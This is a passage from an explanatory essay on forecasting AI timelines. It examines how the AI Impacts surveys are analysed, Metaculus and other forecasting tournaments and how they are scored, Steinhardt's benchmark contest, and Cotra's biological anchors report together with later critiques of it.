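Adamczewski (2024) tested these choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

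The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five people put the probability of HLMI by 2045 at 0%, 5%, 5%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 36% and the median is 5%. Real answers are often this lopsided, so a confident minority can pull the mean well above what the typical respondent thinks. Using the median lowers the combined forecast's probabilities in the early years and raises them later. Adamczewski used the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. There is also a reasonable case for the mean, since the minority may know something the others don't.

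Any single curve also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, he found that a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### The effect of the question

Grace and her colleagues expected the wording to influence the answers, so they varied it on purpose. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the chance of arrival by each. Someone with a settled view would produce the same curve either way. The median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski took from the raw data, look like this:

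| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

(The 40 years was a mistake in the 2016 survey that the researchers kept for consistency.)

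People who chose the years typically put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50%. People who were given the years put it at 30%, and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two groups' dates are 17 and 34 years away, or about 2040 and 2057, with the headline date of 2047 between them. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023. The formats can't explain that shift, however, because both surveys used both formats, and even the group with the later date in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined forecast of 2022.

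The effect of asking about occupations is even larger. The typical respondent asked about HLMI gave it an even chance within 40 years, while the typical respondent asked about the automation of all occupations gave it a 10% chance within 50. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 answers to one and 774 to the other, so the gap is very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups. It has appeared in every survey, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

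Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so big, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed. Respondents who worried about wars or other disasters might therefore have given later dates for occupations, although they would have to be very worried to add 69 years. Second, before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This could easily have led them to give a later date, because someone who has just pictured such a job is less likely to overlook it than someone who reads the words "every task". If so, the later date may be the more considered one, even though it is much less popular.

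The survey also provides some evidence on the other side. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for all occupations. But each person answered about only one area, and some areas are far easier than the whole of human work.

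Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. AI Impacts, in its first report on the 2022 survey, called its own headline figure biased because it left out the occupations question. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions. With his other changes, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined forecast stops people from picking the more exciting date. But if one group misunderstood its question, including its answers makes the forecast worse. Few respondents would also recognise 2073 as their own forecast.

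The surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing than of when HLMI will arrive. The questions stayed the same, so the move to earlier dates in 2023 and again in 2024 is evidence that opinion changed, whichever of the two dates is more accurate.

### Who answers

Most of the public criticism has been about a different part of the survey, the questions on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer in 2023 was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Scientific American* ran an article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". In October 2025 Grace used AI Impacts' *FAQ* to reply to the main objections, and several of her replies also apply to the timelines.

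One complaint is that too few people responded. Grace answers that the 15% rate in 2023 was normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys had found a median response rate of 26%, but a survey with more than 20,000 invitations would be expected to get only about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers that recruited people in a similar way got 4%. This is a fair defence against the charge of carelessness, but the sample could still be biased if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't.

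Grace has better arguments against the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The researchers paid respondents $50 to give people without strong feelings about AI a reason to take part, after a trial showed that this substantially raised the response rate. Only 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Among people who had thought about those effects little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%, so worried activists probably don't explain that result. However, this only checks the answers about risk, and someone unworried about extinction could still be unusually excited about how soon HLMI will come.

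The response rates of different groups suggest that any bias in the dates is modest. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date. The shortage of respondents from the companies that build the most advanced systems may matter more. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey think it probably includes too few people from these companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. If people at these companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as their bosses seem to, this also makes the survey's dates too late.

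Critics have also suspected that people who found the questions silly gave up or skipped them. However, 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and at least 90% of the people who saw any given ordinary question answered it. Skipping can look more common than it was because each respondent saw only some of the questions. Grace calculates that the median chance of extinction would have stayed at 5% even if all the dropouts and skippers had been the least worried people in the sample. This defence would be weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished.

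The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both give money to reduce risks from AI. Grace doubts that this affects the results. She writes that funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the survey to please its funders. The data are also public, so Adamczewski and anyone else can rerun the whole analysis.

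The remaining objection is that AI researchers have no valid way of knowing when HLMI will arrive, however many of them answer. Grace largely accepts this. She and her colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the large effects of wording suggest even the averages are not an accurate guide. But she thinks the guesses are worth collecting, partly because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. Governments also have to guess when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. She treats the numbers as rough estimates and thinks the best response to them is often more research.

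## Metaculus and the online forecasting communities

People in the online forecasting communities publish their probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and score their accuracy, whereas the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys give their predicted dates once and nobody scores them.

### Keeping score

Much of this habit comes from LessWrong, which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its writers thought people should state their confidence as a number so that others could check it later. Some of them logged predictions on PredictionBook, a public website where users entered a claim, a probability and a date, and later marked the claim right or wrong. Users could then see how often their 70% predictions had come true.

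Bloggers also bet against each other, which discourages careless claims. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not wipe out humanity before 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 plus inflation if humanity survives to 2030. The bet amounts to a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so his accepting it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

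Better evidence that people can forecast well came from a tournament on world events that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleague Don Moore won it with the Good Judgment Project, a large group of volunteers. They found that combined predictions can be very accurate and that people get better with practice. They called their best volunteers superforecasters. IARPA also funded SciCast, a site for science and technology questions at George Mason University, but SciCast lost that funding and shut down in 2015.

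A tournament needs a score that gives people no reason to exaggerate. IARPA used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Ten such forecasts with eight successes average

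*(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16*

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened. Someone who said 100% all ten times would score 0.20, so exaggerating doesn't pay. More generally, if an event has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*(p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe.

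Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good score. A person who gives ten events an 80% chance each is perfectly calibrated if eight of them happen, but someone who could tell in advance which eight would happen would get a better score, close to zero.

### Metaculus

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded Metaculus in November 2015 with Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, one of AI Impacts' first funders. According to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, the founders wanted to test whether pooled guesses could be reliable and to help scientists decide which research to prioritise.

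Anyone can sign up to Metaculus. Users compete for points based on their accuracy, how they compare with other users, and how early they predict. In 2016 the site had about 1,300 users, and events they rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. They gave Brexit a 32% chance, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.46, but a single miss like this isn't evidence of poor calibration.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* describes two ways Metaculus has combined forecasts. The "community prediction" is the median of everyone's forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The "Metaculus prediction" comes from a model that weights users and adjusts their probabilities, which Metaculus has refined since 2017. The choice of method seems to matter a lot for AI questions. In an early tally of predictions made a year before AI questions resolved, the community prediction had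 an average Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), slightly worse than always saying 50%, while the Metaculus prediction averaged 0.107. Only 13 questions were old enough to count, so the exact figures mean little. However, the widely quoted AGI dates are community predictions, which did worse in this tally.

In 2023 critics claimed that Metaculus did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus replied that this was true only for a small subset of the questions, or if one considered a Brier score of 0.207 close to chance. A well-calibrated forecaster would get about that score by answering every question with either 71% or 29%. That is only slightly better than chance, and Metaculus found that its forecasts were less accurate on AI questions than on its questions as a whole.

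### Two questions about AGI

Two questions produce most of the AGI dates that people quote from Metaculus. The older one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and Anthony is presumably Aguirre. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that no longer runs;
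- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is much more demanding. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are told to ask hard questions. It also has to assemble a complicated model Ferrari, score well on a broad academic exam and solve programming problems. According to the copy of the rules on Manifold's question of the same name, a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can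 settle the question.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Over four years, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved almost ten years earlier, while its date for weakly general AI barely changed and for a while moved later. In December 2024 the median forecast for weakly general AI was December 2026. By spring 2026 it was April 2028, still about two years away.

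The 2020 starting point is less certain. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives a forecast of roughly 50 years, but doesn't say which question the figure comes from and gives the wrong date for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The question's detailed requirements probably explain much of why the date stayed steady, so the steady date does not show that forecasters saw little progress towards weakly general AI. The SAT requirement allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but developers now train their models on a large part of the public internet, which surely contains more than ten. No company has much reason to retrain a model without them, or to test how fast it learns a 1984 video game, so a very capable AI could fail to qualify because nobody had run the tests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) identifies the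 Turing test as the hardest requirement, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

On 26 October 2026, the middle half of Metaculus's forecast distribution for the arrival of weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. The community therefore gave at least a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed. Some forecasts may have been out of date, but other users may have thought that an existing system already qualified and that the proof would come later.

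The opposite complaint is that a system could meet the criteria without being general. A language model trained specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the video game might pass without being much good at anything else. So the weakly general AI date is a forecast of when a system will pass four tests, and people who quote it as the date of AGI are claiming more than the forecasters did. The general AI question has less of this problem because its tests are broader, but it could stay unresolved for years after AI had transformed office work if robots still couldn't build a model car.

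### The AI progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus that would resolve much sooner. The questions covered computing hardware, AI benchmarks, research papers and the economy. Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind, another forecasting platform, $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament. Its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* describes the contract, which Luke Muehlhauser handled after moving to Open Philanthropy from MIRI.

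The Metaculus tournament ran from December 2020 to April 2021 and had $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* lists $43,500 for performance and $6,500 for the best five written analyses of AI's long-term future. The announcement, *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, promised a massive set of forecasts from which to build "a map of the future of AI".

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Across all the questions, these errors cancelled out. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus had given weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, so the direction of the error depends on what the questions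 measure and when.

Prieto was cautious about concluding that AI improves faster on tests than in its effects on the world, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One was based on a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

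The forecasts were also not very accurate. Most questions had numerical answers, so Prieto used a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for the probability they put near the true answer. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and higher scores are better. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. The prize money hadn't noticeably improved the forecasts, though the questions may have been harder.

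Metaculus has kept adding AI questions, including a series on benchmarks and another based on research questions from the consultancy Arb Research. In October 2026 its forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, to reach 96.5% before 2027. Other groups have set up similar sites. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Powerful Predictions*, the Washington think tank CSET started Foretell to inform technology policy, and the site later became part of INFER, a project RAND now runs.

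### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a smaller contest on Hypermind in August 2021. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. His research group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%.

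The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress, but a Google model called Minerva reached 50.3% in 2022, three years ahead of the forecast (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. They predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had thought scores as high as both results were very unlikely. They did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognising images altered to fool the system.

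The MATH result depended on a coincidence, because Google released its score on the day the question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following years.

Hypermind's software was a better excuse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt checked this against two other forecasts. The MATH result was even more of an outlier for the prediction posted by Eli Lifland, who later joined the AI Futures Project. Lifland thought there was a 90% chance the result would have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who could enter any distribution they liked. Even for 2026, they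 had put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50.3%.

One reader suggested that the forecasters should have been less certain because so few people had tried to build a system for MATH. The top score on an older language benchmark, for instance, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The criticism is fair, though easier to make with hindsight.

Some of them did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt made predictions for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) he compared them with everyone else's. The MATH score reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and he judged that the Metaculus community had done slightly better than him over MATH and MMLU together. Hypermind's forecasters greatly underestimated the MMLU score for the second year in a row. But Steinhardt pointed out that two benchmarks are a small sample, and Minerva's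 results had given everyone a strong warning just before they made these forecasts.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress since then. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was close to the outcome on most benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that one of their mid-January predictions, about METR's time horizons, already looked clearly too conservative.

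### Small print, distant dates and the crowd

Even a question about a test score can be ambiguous. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. A reader asked Steinhardt whether this counted, since the text of the Metaculus question didn't seem to rule it out. Another reader replied that Steinhardt had excluded calculators in a comment on a related question early in 2022. There was a good reason to exclude them, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which tests very little mathematical reasoning. But forecasters who hadn't read the comment might have assumed that such tools were allowed.

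Metaculus writes long resolution criteria largely to prevent disputes, so Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is harsh when he complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". But many important questions don't fit such criteria, and a question precise enough to settle can still miss what its readers want to know. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection that Arb Research prepared for Open Philanthropy, notes that fewer of its questions suit Metaculus than Manifold, a play-money market with looser rules.

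Distant dates are a more serious problem. The two AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, and a user who says 2060 may die before the forecast is scored. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a similar weakness in the 2020–21 tournament. Some questions, usually those more than two years out, would resolve only after the prizes had been paid, so accurate forecasts on them could not win money. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't test forecasts twenty years ahead. In an early tally across all subjects, community predictions made five years ahead averaged 0.278, worse than always saying 50%, though there were only eight of them.

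Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, but points give them no incentive to forecast this question accurately, because nobody would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem in their bet by having one side pay in advance, which a points system cannot do.

Critics also object to listing Metaculus dates alongside expert forecasts, because anyone can enter a number. Metaculus users, like people who answer surveys, may also be unusually keen on AI. Metaculus can't check for this as AI Impacts did, because it has no list of the people who might have answered. The best reply is that the Metaculus crowd beat Hypermind's paid forecasters in 2023, and some of its members know a great deal about AI. One participant in the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's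 score for months before the public did.

The crowd's forecasts on different questions can be inconsistent, even if it has a good record on one of them, because different people answer each question. In October 2026 the median forecast for the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians is only a rough check, and the correct median would probably be later because both distributions have long tails. But 357 people had forecast the wait, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and nobody had to make the two answers agree.

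## Open Philanthropy and the biological anchors report

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, could waste years of grants if it is wrong about AI, whereas Metaculus users lose only points. Muehlhauser wrote his 2015 review for Open Philanthropy's investigation of the risks of advanced AI, and he found that people knew very little about AI timelines.

Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by his test of 95% of occupations, was 10 to 120 years. He added that even this interval was unstable, and that he might well say 15 to 90 years if he forgot his answer and someone asked again.

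He gave little weight to forecasts of when affordable computers would match the brain's computing power, and those forecasts varied widely. One estimate put the date around 2019 and another between 2042 and 2087, while a third implied that hardware equal to a brain already cost about $3 an hour. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survived on its own in the wild. The forecasts roughly agreed with expert surveys, but many of the experts surveyed had probably read the forecasts.

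Muehlhauser also noticed that he could sometimes change another forecaster's mind about part of their reasoning, such as what to make of old failed predictions, without much change to their forecast date. He suspected that people had never based their dates on the reasons they gave, and that this might be true of him too.

Karnofsky could justify grants on AI in 2016 despite this uncertainty because his case required only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. That gave Open Philanthropy a specific claim to check.

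### How much computation trained the brain?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked on a fuller forecast from about May 2019 to July 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked her for the forecast because it probably controlled most of the money in AI safety and wanted to get its decisions right. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked people not to post its graphics on social media, since its conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors. The report is over 200 pages long, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) guessed that few people had read all of it but that it had influenced many AI safety researchers.

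Cotra again used the brain as a reference point, but she estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a "transformative model", rather than when a computer would match the brain's speed. She defined this as a single AI model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. To address the old worry about software, she assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough if developers scaled them up with a large but not astronomical amount of computation.

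Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, or even whether to count one childhood or all of evolution. So Cotra used six estimates, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs from birth to the age of 32. The initial estimate was about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra thought this was too low, because engineers usually fall short of nature's efficiency and because it implied that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game *StarCraft II*, could well have been transformative. The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

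Three more anchors take only the brain's processing power from biology and use experience with artificial neural networks for the rest:

*training compute = operations per subjective second × horizon × number of data points*

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The number of data points depends on the size of the model, and Cotra estimated it partly from experiments with existing language models. The horizon is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, it is about one second. For a model that has to learn how to master new video games, it could be hours, because each attempt at learning a game takes that long. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty,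 and split its possible values into three ranges.

The genome anchor also uses the brain's processing power, but the model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The anchor's horizon is several years because natural selection takes years to test a genome.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
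| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None (all the anchors are far too low) | – | 10% |

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. She set a limit on each trend, capping spending, for example, at 1% of the largest country's GDP, a figure based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

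Combining the two halves, Cotra estimated that transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her probability for 2036 was about 15%, which narrowly supported Karnofsky's claim. She thought the model overestimated the chance of AI arriving early, because something unforeseen, such as regulation, could delay it. She thought it underestimated the chance of AI arriving by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

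### Nine orders of magnitude

An invented example shows how much the date depends on the growth rates. Suppose a transformative model needs a billion times (nine orders of magnitude) more effective compute than developers had in 2020. If effective compute grows tenfold every 2 years, they reach that level in 9 × 2 = 18 years, or 2038. If it grows tenfold every 3.5 years, they need 31.5 years and reach it in about 2051. The annual growth factors, 3.2 and 1.9, don't look very different. Cotra's own rates after 2025 work out at about tenfold every 2.6 years, until the limits start to matter.

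If the model needs ten times more compute than the forecaster thought, the predicted date is only 2 years later at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. However, the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so their dates are 26 years apart even at the faster rate.

Cotra's estimated date depended heavily on growth rates that nobody was measuring well in 2020. Epoch, which launched in 2022, made measuring them one of its main jobs.

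### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers could then build the rest. If AI made human researchers ten times faster, an AI scientist that would have taken them ten years to develop would take one. Writing code also gives quick feedback, so a model might learn to do it with short horizons, which need far less computation.

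Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates she assumed, correcting this error moves her forecast date by only two or three years.

However, Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, and she took this as a small reason to expect slower progress. She wrote this less than four months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

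Readers found it odd that the new numbers implied a chance of 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1 point a year in the decade after that. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing too fast to last, so the chance per year should fall once the boom ended. That explains why the chance would fall at some point, but as one reader pointed out, she would have to be quite sure that the boom would end around 2040 for it to fall so sharply then.

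The revision had little effect on grants. Cotra wrote that, in theory, Open Philanthropy should now spend more on AI and less on areas such as biological risks. But it had already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and evaluate grants. She expected her own behaviour to change most, since she would be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting. So a ten-year change in the median mattered much less to Open Philanthropy than whether AI had a significant chance of arriving soon.

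### What the model got wrong

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander argued that the report's structure had held up but that its predicted date was about twenty years too late. AI has improved largely because developers used more computation, as Cotra expected, and better algorithms have multiplied the effect of that computation. This was a controversial way to think about AI in 2020, and Alexander admits that he then found it deeply unintuitive.

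Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so calling Cotra's forecast "twenty years too late" only compares it with other forecasts. Alexander puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. If that range is too early, her forecast was less wrong than it looks. But her growth rates can already be checked, and John Crox did this in 2025 using Epoch AI's data.

The worst error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Computing power for training grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms made it about three times as efficient, so effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. At that rate the nine orders of magnitude in the example take less than nine years, and the date becomes 2028. (Growth this fast can't go on for long, because the cost of a training run would soon become a noticeable share of GDP.)

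Alexander thinks Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, but that seems a little generous. Her rates imply that computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year after 2025, roughly half the factor Epoch AI found, although she expected faster growth before then. She also left out changes in the length of training runs. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043 but underestimated growth in effective compute too.

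Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithms. Her main source was one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program called AlexNet to recognise images equally well, so the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She also had Paul Christiano's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study, which suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

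Cotra then chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's. Researchers can work directly on improving their benchmark scores, but they can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so she expected slower progress towards one. This was a sensible argument, and Grace had said something similar about her own figures, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Most of the error, however, was already in Hernandez and Brown's data. Their figure, a halving every 16 months, is progress of only 68% a year, so Cotra's date would have been too late even if she had used it unchanged.

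### Are the anchors arbitrary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called this kind of forecast a trick that never works, thought the model would have failed even with better growth rates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) restates his objection with an example. Someone who estimates the number of car dealerships in America by combining five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, will usually end up within a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. This works because the person roughly understands how people buy cars. Nobody has a similar understanding of what intelligence requires, so a guess about it may be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other such guesses doesn't help.

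Critics attack the evolution anchor most often. More than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes, which seem to have nothing to do with how humans became intelligent. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes without them. He is right about the median, because the running total of the weights, counted from the lowest anchor, reaches half in the row for horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days. The critics answer that a method that produced an anchor based mostly on nematodes shouldn't be trusted for the middle anchors either. If an economist gave a 10% chance to an alien visit that multiplied GDP and a 10% chance to the return of Christ, a government would worry about the other 80% of the forecast, even if the extremes balanced.

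Cotra estimated that AI is about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on a reader's observation that this estimate came from comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip with the brain. Most of these comparisons have little to do with AI algorithms and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The estimate therefore contained very little information about the state of AI in 2020, which it was supposed to describe. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

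It also weakens one of the report's defences. In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's imagined dialogue between the two sides, Open Philanthropy points out that the same method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years. A model with a fixed requirement and steady growth will give the same date whenever anyone runs it, so this consistency offers little reassurance, even though bad forecasts of AI tend to move later as time passes. Yudkowsky replies in the dialogue that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate showing that AGI is 30 years away.

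Basing the forecast on the brain can even push it in the wrong direction. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that developers had been training models on too little data, and could get better results from the same computation with smaller models and more data. This should bring AI closer. But Cotra had based the size of her model on the brain, so the finding meant that a model of that size needed more data, and she counted it as a reason for later dates. One reader found it strange to trust the anchors so much that a more efficient way to train AI could make it seem further away.

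Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. As Epoch AI explains, training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, and someone may find a cheaper way first. The date when someone could afford the training run is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. This is the best defence of the report, and today's forecasts of earlier dates are consistent with it. However, Cotra later wrote that the model's probabilities were roughly her own overall view in 2020, so she wasn't using it only as an upper limit then. People also quoted 2050 as a best guess.

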